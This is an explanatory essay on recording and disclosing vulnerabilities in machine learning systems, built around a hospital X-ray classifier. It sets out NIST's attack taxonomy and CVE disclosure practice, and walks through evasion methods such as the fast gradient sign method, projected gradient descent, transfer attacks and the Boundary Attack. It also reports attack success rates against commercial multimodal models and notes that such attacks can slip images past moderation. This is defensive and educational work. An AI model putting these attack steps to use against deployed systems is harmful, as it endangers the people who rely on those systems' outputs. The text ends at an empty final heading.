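# Documenting Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Systems

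## What counts as a vulnerability in a machine learning system?

A machine learning system is software that gets part of its behaviour from data. To build one that recognises pneumonia, a developer collects X-rays that doctors have labelled. A training program then adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the system's answers mostly agree with the labels. The developer doesn't write any rules for recognising pneumonia. Other software loads the weights from a file and applies them to new images.

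Some attackers exploit flaws that can occur in any networked software, such as a missing login check. Others target the part of the system learned from data, for example by altering an image so that the model mislabels it or by slipping bad examples into the training set. Adversarial machine learning is the study of this second kind of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers in the field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

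Ordinary software has had a public system for recording vulnerabilities since 1999. Each record includes an identifier, the name of an affected product and, where possible, the type of mistake that caused the problem. Some machine learning vulnerabilities fit this format well and others fit it badly, depending on which part of the machine learning system has gone wrong.

### A hospital classifier, from data to users

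Suppose a hospital builds a classifier that flags chest X-rays likely to show pneumonia. The hospital's doctors and a few outside clinics send it images over a network.

The hospital first collects data, taking scans from its archive and adding a public dataset for variety. Anyone who can add, change or relabel images at this stage can influence what the model learns, and the public dataset is probably the easier target. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put other content there.

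Training comes next, and few teams start from scratch. The hospital takes a general image model from an outside supplier and trains it further on X-rays, so a dishonest supplier could hide unwanted behaviour in the model. An attacker could also tamper with the training code or the open-source libraries it uses, including the random number generator. If several hospitals train one model together by each sending weight updates to a central server (federated learning), any of them could send a malicious update.

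The finished weights are stored in a file, which anyone with write access can replace and anyone with read access can copy. The serving software then loads the weights, checks who is calling, decodes each image, runs the model and returns a label with a confidence score. This software can have any of the usual vulnerabilities of web software.

Finally, users can attack the system without breaking into it. A clinic with a valid login can send altered images, or thousands of images, and study the scores it gets back. If another hospital program uses the label to decide which patient a doctor sees first, a wrong label can harm a patient before anyone has checked it.

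### Security policies and the words that depend on them

Security engineers usually sort harms by three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read something, here the patients' scans and perhaps the model's weights. Integrity means nobody can change data, software or results without permission. Availability means the service works when its users need it.

A vulnerability is a condition in a system that lets someone violate its security policy, for example by reading, changing or disabling what they should not. In the glossary of CWE, the public list of weakness types, a security policy is the set of valid behaviours, properties and resources of a product in operation, and it is generally implicit in what the code does or what the programmer assumed. The policy is easy to infer for a file server, since everyone agrees that strangers should not read private files.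 It is harder to infer for the hospital's classifier, because people may never have decided that two scans which look identical to a radiologist must get the same label.

The CVE Program, which runs the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has widened its definition of a vulnerability. It first described a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component, resulting from a weakness, that someone could exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (CVE Program, 2020). Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) add a clause about conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy. A semicolon joins the clauses, so a reader could take them as one definition or two. The word "behaviours" at least leaves room to argue that something a model learned can count as a vulnerability.

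A weakness is a general type of mistake that can produce vulnerabilities, each of which is one occurrence of that mistake in one product. CWE arranges weaknesses from abstract to specific. "Incorrect Calculation" is near the top. "Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory" is much further down, and is specific enough that a programmer can look for it and prevent it.

"Flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability". It covers any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, with or without an attacker. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from the AI Vulnerability Database, an open catalogue that takes public contributions. In the example, a model that rates the sentiment of text showed a bias by country when it rated a neutral sentence about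 where a film was shot. Because no attacker was involved, this is a flaw and not a vulnerability, despite the database's name.

An incident is a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred, though usage of this term varies too. Krawczyk and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events, also accepts alleged harms and near-harms. An entry there therefore does not establish that harm took place.

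A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack, such as a cap on the number of images each clinic can send per day. A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can change. In one possible threat model for the hospital, the attacker works at an outside clinic and wants to learn whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. She can send images and read scores, but she cannot see the weights or alter anything. Without a threat model, "the classifier is secure" has no definite meaning, because the classifier might withstand her attack but fail immediately against someone with a copy of the weights.

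### Bugs, tampering and learned behaviour

If the serving software saves each uploaded scan under the file name the sender supplies, a sender who puts "../" in the name can write outside the upload folder and overwrite other files. This is a bug in the software around the model, an instance of the pathname weakness above, and it would be just as serious whatever program processed the uploads. A programmer can remove the vulnerability by finding and correcting the faulty lines.

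Tampering with data or weights can compromise a model even when the training code works as intended. Suppose someone with access to the training archive adds a small mark to a few hundred scans that show pneumonia and labels them healthy. The finished model then returns "healthy" for any scan with the mark. Changing the code won't fix this, so the hospital has to find and remove the bad scans and train the model again. It also has to find out how the intruder got into the archive, which may well have been through an ordinary software vulnerability.

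A model can be attacked even when its code is correct and no one has tampered with its training data or weights file. An outsider can change a scan so slightly that a radiologist would see no difference, yet the model's label changes. Vassilev and colleagues cite well-known examples in which researchers altered images so that a model classified stop signs as speed limit signs. This behaviour is part of what the model learned, so developers cannot remove it by correcting a line of code or shutting out an intruder. More training may reduce it, but no one can guarantee that it is gone. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

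Whether this last case is a vulnerability depends on the hospital's policy. If the policy is that nobody who submits a scan should be able to steer the result with invisible changes, then the behaviour lets someone violate it and meets the definition. Whether it should receive an entry in the public catalogue is a separate dispute. If the model merely does badly on a rare form of pneumonia, without an attacker, it has a flaw, perhaps a dangerous one, but not a vulnerability. Vassilev and colleagues leave such inaccuracy out of their taxonomy, along with conventional attacks on the platform a model runs on.

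In practice the cases overlap, since a sender who can overwrite files through the upload bug may also be able to overwrite the weights.

### NIST's classification of attacks

The NIST taxonomy treats predictive systems, such as the hospital's classifier, separately from generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. Within each, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the life-cycle stage at which the attack happens. Three of the goals match the properties above, although researchers in this field usually write "privacy" where other security engineers write "confidentiality", and use it to cover leaks of both training data and secrets about the model. Generative systems add another goal, misuse, which has no counterpart in the older triad. In a misuse attack, the attacker wants the system to do something its owner has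 tried to prevent.

| Attacker's goal | Attacks during training | Attacks after training |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Poisoning that ruins the model's general performance | Energy-latency attacks, whose inputs make the model slow or costly to run; prompt injection |
| Integrity | Targeted poisoning, aimed at a few chosen inputs; backdoor poisoning | Evasion; prompt injection |
| Privacy | Backdoor poisoning of generative models | Membership inference; reconstruction of training data; property inference, which reveals facts about the training set as a whole; model extraction; prompt injection |
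| Misuse (generative systems only) | Backdoor poisoning whose trigger unlocks forbidden outputs | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions; further training that removes its refusals |

Poisoning means inserting or changing training data to alter what a model learns. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour activated by a chosen trigger, such as the mark on the scans. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Membership inference, the clinic worker's aim, means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Model extraction means querying a model to recover its weights or copy its behaviour. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, a fault that Vassilev and colleagues compare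 with the one behind decades of attacks on databases.

Not every attack fits into a single stage. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants the backdoor during training and later has to get the trigger into an input. For predictive systems, this is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training data and later inputs.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries, which is roughly the position of an outside clinic. Gray-box attackers fall in between. One might know the architecture but not the weights, or have X-rays similar to those the hospital used. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the interface that every user has. Researchers study white-box attacks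 because an attacker with full knowledge is the hardest test of a defence.

Each class of attack also has a code (evasion is NISTAML.022), which helps different documents refer to the same class. The codes need a little care, because NIST's publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the report's index of codes begins.

### How a public record comes into being

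Five abbreviations are common in writing about vulnerabilities. CVE, or Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue that gives each accepted vulnerability an identifier, so that a supplier, a researcher and a hospital can be sure they mean the same problem. A CNA, or CVE Numbering Authority, is an organisation authorised to assign those identifiers; many CNAs are software suppliers that cover their own products. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of weakness. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10 according to how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm follows. NIST runs the NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity, product and weakness data to CVE records.

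Suppose a researcher finds the upload bug in a widely used image server that the hospital downloaded. She asks the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the supplier, for an identifier. If the supplier is not a CNA, she can ask MITRE, the corporation that maintains the catalogue and serves as a CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers that the supplier make the request, but it accepts one from the discoverer if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. Under the rules of the CVE Program, if a CNA declines a request about a public vulnerability or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign the identifier.

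The CNA then publishes the record to the CVE List. It should do this within 24 hours of making the identifier public and must do it within 72. The record typically reaches the NVD within another hour. If the supplier contests the finding, the record can carry a "disputed" tag.

Until April 2026, the NVD's analysts aimed to give every record a CWE type, a CVSS score, and a machine-readable statement of the affected products, which a hospital's scanning tools can match against its own software. After submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to do this for every record. It now gives priority to vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of those that attackers have exploited, vulnerabilities in software the federal government uses, and vulnerabilities in certain critical software, such as programs that run with elevated privileges.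 Other records still appear in the NVD, and users can ask for the extra data. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one, so the only score shown for the hospital's image server may be the supplier's.

### Internal registers, public records and user information

The public record is one of three documents in which the upload bug might appear, and they serve different readers.

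The hospital's security team keeps an internal register of risks and controls. An entry might give the relevant part of the system, the threat model, the likely harm, the control in place, the person responsible and the date of the last check. The register covers suspicions and unsolved problems as well as confirmed vulnerabilities. The hospital keeps it private because a list of unsolved problems would help an attacker.

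The public vulnerability record is much narrower. It describes one vulnerability in at least one named product, with enough detail for strangers to identify the problem. Under the CVE Program rules, CNAs should not assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. The image server qualifies, but a model that the hospital trained for itself and never released probably does not, however serious its problems.

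Suppliers publish security information for users so that the people who run or rely on a product know which version to install, which setting to change, or which images not to trust. A supplier that acts as a CNA must publish this information where anyone can read it without a login, and it must not contradict the supplier's CVE records. Suppliers can also publish it for problems that have no CVE identifier, such as the scan with invisible changes. Even if no CNA ever assigned that problem an identifier, the hospital would enter it in the register and could warn the clinics to accept only images that come directly from the scanner.

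## Why write vulnerabilities down?

There are several separate reasons to write vulnerabilities down. A private register is enough for some of them, while others depend on publication. The hospital could instead keep no records and fix problems as it finds them, which might work for a while if the team is small and talks every day.

### Who needs the record

Suppose a technician at an outside clinic discovers the upload bug and mentions it to a radiologist, who agrees that someone should look into it. Nobody does, because it is nobody's job. A register entry with an owner and a due date makes it someone's job and lets a manager see when it is overdue. US regulators have treated the lack of any such process as a failing in itself. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a November 2021 policy paper by Dempsey and Grotto, cites Federal Trade Commission complaints against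 the phone maker HTC and the camera maker TRENDnet. In cases like these, the commission alleged that a company has unreasonable security if it lacks an adequate way to receive and address vulnerability reports.

Vulnerabilities should also be written down because retraining can bring them back. Suppose a hospital discovers that faint changes to a scan can flip its model's label. It adds a few thousand altered scans, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrains the model, and the attack mostly stops working. A year later, another engineer retrains the model for a new scanner and leaves the altered scans out. The old fault can return, and the usual accuracy figures won't reveal it because they come from unaltered scans. In ordinary software, a corrected line stays corrected until someone edits it, but retraining can change every weight in a model. The hospital therefore has to keep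 the altered scans as a test, run it on each new version, and record why the test exists, because otherwise someone will probably delete it to save time.

A deployer, meaning an organisation that runs a system others may have built, can add controls only for weaknesses it knows about. Dempsey and Grotto describe researchers who fooled an antivirus product based on machine learning by appending strings from a popular video game to malicious files. The product had learned to score those strings as harmless. A company that knows about this weakness can run a second scanner that works differently. Many organisations seem to know little about such attacks. In a Microsoft survey that Dempsey and Grotto cite, 25 of 28 organisations lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems. The sample is tiny and several years old, so it is poor evidence of how common the problem is today.

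A written record also warns other users of the same component. Some vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, have CVE identifiers, so a hospital that lists the libraries it uses can look them up. Dempsey and Grotto write that a custom model may look unique but still inherit vulnerabilities, possibly in a worse form, from the pre-trained general model it was built on. They therefore want the bill of materials, the machine-readable list of what a system is built from, to include any pre-trained models.

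Auditors need written records because they arrive after the event. If an intruder has slipped marked scans into the training archive, an auditor will ask whether the hospital removed them all before it retrained the model. She can't tell from the model's weights, so she needs the list of deleted files, the date of the training run and the test results. Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. A US executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to review their uses of AI against a set of principles, including resilience to adversarial manipulation, and to fix or retire any that fell short. An agency can hardly do this for a system if nobody recorded its tests.

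### What is different about a learned fault

These arguments apply to any software, but some are stronger for machine learning because many learned faults have no patch. Dempsey and Grotto give the example of defensive distillation, a training method that its inventors proposed for making neural networks more robust. Other researchers soon devised three attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence. The record of an unpatched learned fault matters for as long as anyone uses the model, because the only protection comes from controls around it, whereas the record of an ordinary bug is mostly of historical interest once everyone has installed the patch. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that fixes for machine learning will be slower and less perfect, and that more of the responsibility will pass from suppliers to users. Users need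 to be told what is wrong before they can take on that responsibility.

Staff turnover also does more damage in machine learning than in conventional software. A programmer who inherits old code can at least read it, but a model's weights don't show which scans the previous engineer excluded or which attacks she tried and failed to stop. If she leaves without writing this down, her successor may have to rediscover it by experiment.

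Learned faults are also harder to describe. The upload bug can be exploited nearly every time, whereas an attack on a model may work on some inputs and fail on others. One team that Dempsey and Grotto cite changed a single pixel per image and fooled three neural networks on 69%, 72% and 64% of the images it tested. A record that the model can be fooled is therefore of little use without the success rate, the kind of input and the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. All of these can change after retraining, so each result applies to only one version of the weights. If the hospital retrains every month, it must also repeat the tests every month, or the register will fill up with results for models it no longer runs.

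If most models share faults that nobody can fix, a deployer could assume that every model is vulnerable without waiting for a report. Dempsey and Grotto largely accept this, and say that risk assessments should lean towards expecting a model to be vulnerable. But they point out that the danger depends on where an organisation uses the model and what the model connects to. A specific record is still useful because a deployer can learn from it how hard an attack is on its own system and whether its present controls stop the attack.

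### The policy argument

Dempsey and Grotto want existing security policies to cover machine learning. They conclude that rules written for vulnerabilities in general already apply to models, because attacks on models breach confidentiality, integrity and availability just as other attacks do. They add that an attack on integrity can also make a system unavailable, if people stop trusting its results and the operator has to take it offline.

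Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a dilemma over whether policies that already cover AI should mention it explicitly. Naming AI encourages people to treat it as a separate subject, but if a policy leaves it out, many readers won't realise that it is included. He and Grotto recommend explicit wording for now, starting with the US government, which can influence private suppliers through what it buys.

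A vulnerability report should lead to analysis and then to a fix, or to a measure that makes the attack harder or less harmful. Sometimes the right measure is to withdraw the model.

Dempsey and Grotto argue mainly by analogy with ordinary security, and they offer no measurement showing that reports about models have reduced attacks on them. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2020) were more hesitant. They imagined giving CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning and, as Dempsey and Grotto report, ended without a strong recommendation. But they did find that researchers who know about flaws in algorithms have no clear line of communication with the people who run the systems. Dempsey and Grotto reply that organisations can start handling reports before anyone settles whether these flaws should get CVE identifiers. They concede, though,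 that when a contract requires a supplier to patch all known vulnerabilities, the parties often take this to mean only those with a CVE identifier.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Publishing a vulnerability may make the supplier patch it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, with records from the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made suppliers 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Suppliers fixed severe vulnerabilities faster and responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not handled.

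These estimates come from observational data, so they depend on how the data are analysed. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plots the same study's data as simple survival curves and contrasts them with the popular belief that publicity makes suppliers act faster. The curves compare published vulnerabilities with private ones without adjusting for other differences between them. If the private reports were more severe, suppliers would have had another reason to fix them quickly. The curves therefore don't refute the study's estimate, but they show that it depends on adjusting for such differences.

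Faster patches are only half of the matter, because publication also informs attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out both effects in a small model. Let *n* be the fraction of systems with the vulnerability and θ the fraction of users who have patched. An attack on a random system then succeeds with probability *n*(1 − θ). An attacker who launches *k* attacks can expect a profit of

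ρ*kn*(1 − θ) − *C*₀ − *ck*

where ρ is the value of one success, *C*₀ the cost of getting a working exploit and *c* the cost of each attempt. A patch raises θ, which makes attacks less profitable. But it can also show attackers where the mistake was, and this lowers *C*₀. Theory alone can't say which effect is larger.

To find out, they used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate traffic. The records covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers matched the traffic against the signatures of known attacks on 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. On average, patched vulnerabilities drew more attacks than unpatched ones, whether secret or published. After the researchers controlled for time, the effect of patching depended on whether the vulnerability was already public. Patching a public vulnerability reduced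 attacks, although they rose gradually afterwards. Patching a secret one caused a spike in attacks, which then faded. Attacks on secret vulnerabilities rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly.

The findings on secret vulnerabilities rest on few cases. Of the 328 vulnerabilities, only 38 were secret in the first period and 5 in the last. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

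In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec security products. They identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

This result is compatible with the honeypot result because the two studies sampled different things. Bilge and Dumitras selected vulnerabilities for which a working exploit already existed, so other criminals could copy it once it became known. They also found that before disclosure, 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the machines in the data. Secrecy therefore left a fairly small number of victims exposed for a long time, and disclosure then put far more people at risk until they patched.

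How well these findings apply to machine learning depends on the fault. The upload bug is a fault in ordinary software, so the findings apply to it about as well as to any program today. Even for ordinary software, the data are old, and a supplier that runs a model on its own servers can now update it for every customer at once.

The findings on patching speed are of little use for a learned fault without a patch, because publicity can't speed up a fix that nobody knows how to make. The attacker model is more useful. With no patch, θ stays at zero. Publication can still lower *C*₀, and only a fall in *n* can discourage attackers, which requires hospitals to add effective controls or stop using the classifier. Publishing such a fault is therefore riskier than publishing an ordinary bug, and whether it is justified depends heavily on whether the notice gives users something they can do.

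### Attackers, paperwork and blame

The evidence on attacks is more relevant to publishing vulnerabilities than to recording them, since a private register doesn't help attackers unless it leaks. Whether to tell outsiders is a harder question. Arora and colleagues summarise Rescorla's (2004) argument that finding vulnerabilities improves software too little to justify disclosing them. This objection looks even stronger when nobody can fix the fault. But a hospital that hears of such a fault can decide not to buy the model, or can have a radiologist check its results.

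Disclosing how a model was built carries a similar risk. Dempsey and Grotto note that naming a training dataset helps buyers judge how reliable the model is, but also helps anyone who wants to poison the dataset. They call this tension undeniable and don't claim to resolve it.

Records can also become paperwork that nobody acts on. Dempsey and Grotto observe that some organisations invite vulnerability reports without having the resources to handle them. Governments have trouble with their own documents too. The December 2020 order called for a public roadmap on AI guidance by June 2021, but Dempsey and Grotto reported in November that none had appeared. Public databases also contain mistakes. It is sensible to keep only the entries that someone will use, and to attach each one to a test, a control or a decision. Even with this advice, an organisation that is short of staff may fill in the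 forms and skip the tests.

Suppliers also have reason to avoid listing faults they cannot fix, because an injured patient's lawyer could use the list to show what they knew and when. Dempsey and Grotto think that the law on negligence and defective products may push suppliers to change or remove models they know to be vulnerable. Firms also lost market value when vulnerabilities in their products became public, according to Telang and Wattal (2005), a study cited by Arora and colleagues.

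Keeping no records is also risky, since the complaints against HTC and TRENDnet concerned how those companies handled reports of vulnerabilities. A supplier that can show the warning it issued and the controls it added can probably defend itself better than one that knew about a vulnerability and wrote nothing down. But this gives little incentive to a supplier that prefers not to look for vulnerabilities. A duty to keep records would affect such a supplier only if it also had to test its systems.

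### Staged and restricted disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and instant publication. The finder reports the vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishes later. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that sets a protected period during which the supplier can prepare a patch. The length of the period affects how quickly the patch arrives and how good it is. A 2004 analysis by Arora, Telang and colleagues found that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy. The public body could do better by shortening the period to push the supplier to release the patch sooner.

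Delaying disclosure normally gives the supplier time to make a fix. But Dempsey and Grotto point out that the supplier may have no remedy for a learned fault, however long the researcher waits. The delay then has to serve another purpose, such as giving hospitals time to add controls or other suppliers time to test their own models. An attack developed on one model often works on others, so telling a single supplier is not enough. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call for shared reporting infrastructure and protection for outside researchers who report flaws. Many suppliers aren't ready even for a single private report. Piao, Li and Woods found that 36% of the 264 AI suppliers they examined had no established disclosure policy.

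Another option is to restrict the details indefinitely. For the altered scans, a public notice could identify the affected version and the images clinics can trust. The program that alters the scans would go only to the supplier, the hospitals that run the model and a few trusted testers. This gives most users what they need, though outsiders can't check the claim. Restriction also works only while the method is hard to rediscover, and the private details won't reach hospitals that nobody knew were running the model.

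## How can inputs and training data be used to manipulate a model?

Attackers can manipulate a model through its inputs (evasion), its training data (poisoning) or, for a language model, the text it reads (prompt injection). An owner can't simply close these channels, because a classifier has to accept images and learn from examples, and an assistant has to read documents. In evasion, a program that alters scans so that a classifier mislabels them can be very short, which limits how much a supplier gains by keeping it private. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published its main step, a line of arithmetic, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

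### A small change to every pixel

Evasion is older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could get past simple filters by adding "good words" to their messages. Such a filter adds up the scores of all the words in a message, so enough innocent words can outweigh the suspicious ones. Attacks on image classifiers work in much the same way, but they change pixels instead of adding words.

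During training, a program measures how wrong the model is on each example with a number called the loss. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The list of these rates of change is called the gradient, and the program uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker with a copy of the model can keep the weights fixed and instead calculate how the loss would change if each pixel in an image became slightly brighter.

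Write *x* for the original image, *J* for the loss, and *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the attacker changes the *n* pixels by small amounts *η*₁ to *η*ₙ, the loss becomes approximately

*J*(*x* + *η*) ≈ *J*(*x*) + *η*₁*g*₁ + *η*₂*g*₂ + … + *η*ₙ*g*ₙ

She wants the right-hand side to be as large as possible, but she allows no pixel to change by more than ε, so that the image still looks the same. Each pixel makes its own separate contribution to the sum. The best choice is therefore to move every pixel by the full ε, upwards where *g* is positive and downwards where it is negative:

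*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(*g*)

Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method.

A very simple classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Take an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "pneumonia" if the total is above zero. The weights have an average absolute size of 0.05, and a particular scan scores +1.5. The attacker now changes each pixel by 0.05, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Provided that no pixel is too close to black or white to move that far, every one of these changes lowers the score, and together they lower it by

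784 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.96

The score drops from +1.5 to −0.46 and the label changes to "healthy".

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If every weight had a size of 0.05 and each pixel moved up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.07. This is why a classifier can classify grainy images accurately and still fail against an attacker.

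The shift also grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same. At 224 by 224 pixels, with the same average weight, moving every pixel by one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale would shift the score by almost 10. Models with more inputs may well have smaller weights, so the real effect is probably smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, also 784 pixels each, with ε at 0.25. A simple classifier that told 3s from 7s got 1.6% of the original images wrong and 99% of the altered ones. A neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is fairly large, though people can still read the digits. On a colour photograph, 0.007 was enough to change another network's answer, and nobody could see the difference. The hospital therefore can't treat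 a high confidence score as a sign that a scan is untouched.

It is less clear whether the simple classifier explains what happens in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers make neural networks behave in nearly linear ways so that they are easier to train. Many networks divide their inputs into regions, and inside each region the output is exactly a weighted sum. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its altered copy should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that the network behaves less linearly along the attacker's direction than along a random one. This is a serious problem for the explanation, but the attack still works because it only needs the gradient to point in roughly the right direction.

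### Repeated steps

A single-step attack uses the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide a little further away. An iterated attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a pixel moves more than ε from its original value, the program brings it back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this method, called projected gradient descent, as their standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

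The researchers tested whether an attacker could do much better by starting somewhere else. For several images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points within the permitted range. The attack ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients would do much better. They couldn't rule out a few altered images with much higher losses that gradients fail to find, so the result is evidence about gradient-based attacks, not a proof of security.

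### Attackers without the weights

An outside clinic that only sends scans and reads labels cannot calculate the gradient of the hospital's model, but it can train its own model, alter scans to fool that model, and send them to the hospital. This often works because images that fool one model tend to fool others trained for the same task.

The attacker doesn't need the hospital's training data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), researchers generated artificial inputs, used the target model to label them, and trained a substitute model on the results. Images altered to fool the substitute also fooled a classifier hosted by MetaMind 84.24% of the time. The rate was 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. The substitute can also be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found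 that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could both serve as substitutes for every technique it studied except decision trees.

Other attackers use queries alone. If the service returns confidence scores, an attacker can change the input slightly, see how the score moves, and estimate the gradient from that. Hiding the scores blocks this method. But Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the label is enough. Their Boundary Attack would run roughly as follows against the hospital:

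1. The attacker has a scan that shows pneumonia and wants the label "healthy". She starts with a quite different scan that already gets this label.
2. She makes a small random change that keeps the image equally far from the pneumonia scan, and checks the label.
3. If the label is still "healthy", she moves the image slightly towards the pneumonia scan and checks again. She discards any change that loses the label.
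4. She adjusts the size of the random changes so that about half of them keep the label, and repeats until she can get no closer.

The attacker ends up with an image that looks like the pneumonia scan but that the model labels "healthy". On ResNet-50, a standard photo classifier, the median squared change per pixel was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Two strong attacks with full access to the model needed 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so this method, which has restricted access, did about as well. It also got past defensive distillation, a defence that had already failed against other attacks.

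The drawback for the attacker is that these attacks need many queries, because every trial step uses at least one. Later researchers have worked on reducing the number. *ADBA* (2024) compares two possible directions of change without first finding exactly where the label flips, a step that used many of the queries in earlier methods. A daily cap on images per clinic makes such attacks slower and easier to notice, but it does little against transferred images, because the attacker can do nearly all the work on her own computer and send the hospital only the finished scan.

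Language models are open to similar methods. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, describe attacks that use a model's judgements about which of several inputs is better to improve the next attempt. They add that larger and better-calibrated models can be more vulnerable to these attacks. That claim needs better support than their survey gives. A language model extracted much of its material, and it lists GPT-2, a text model of a different design, among convolutional networks.

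### Signs, objects and commercial models

Altering a file is easier than altering a physical object. A camera sees a road sign from many angles and in changing light, and a small rotation can be enough to undo a carefully calculated change. Attackers can allow for this, as researchers showed when they 3D-printed a toy turtle whose surface pattern made a Google classifier label it a rifle from any angle. A team at the security company McAfee put a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign, and a driver-assistance system in a Tesla then drove 50 miles per hour over the limit. Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google, objected that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can just remove the sign. His objection is a good reason not to exaggerate the danger on roads, but it offers the hospital little reassurance, because clinics send it files and an attacker there doesn't have to account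 for cameras or weather.

The most recent work is on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Suppliers of commercial models keep the weights secret, but many of these models start from pretrained image encoders, and an encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers in roughly the same way wherever it is used. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They adjust a source image, within a limit on each pixel, until several public encoders produce similar numbers for it and a target image. They match both the whole images and groups of small patches, varying the brightness and colour balance as they do so to make the result depend less on the peculiarities of one encoder. A person still sees the source image, but a commercial model asked to describe it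 may describe the target.

Published success rates for such attacks vary widely. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.20% against Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and 76.50% against Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports 3.3% to 15.0% across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, counting an attempt as a success only if it scores at least 0.9 for similarity to the target. The attacks are different, but the strict threshold probably explains much of the gap. The average similarity against Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.613, so a looser threshold would count many more attempts as successes. An attacker may not need a close match, since any harmless description would get a forbidden picture past an automatic moderator.

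A newer model may be more or less vulnerable than an older one. Claude 4.7 did worse than its predecessor in the test above, whereas *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models harder to fool than the small GPT-4.1 models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), another study of transferred images, warns that its rates don't show that every other model or application is equally vulnerable. It adds that suppliers can update a hosted model at any time, so repeating the test later may give a different result.

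### Adversarial training and its price

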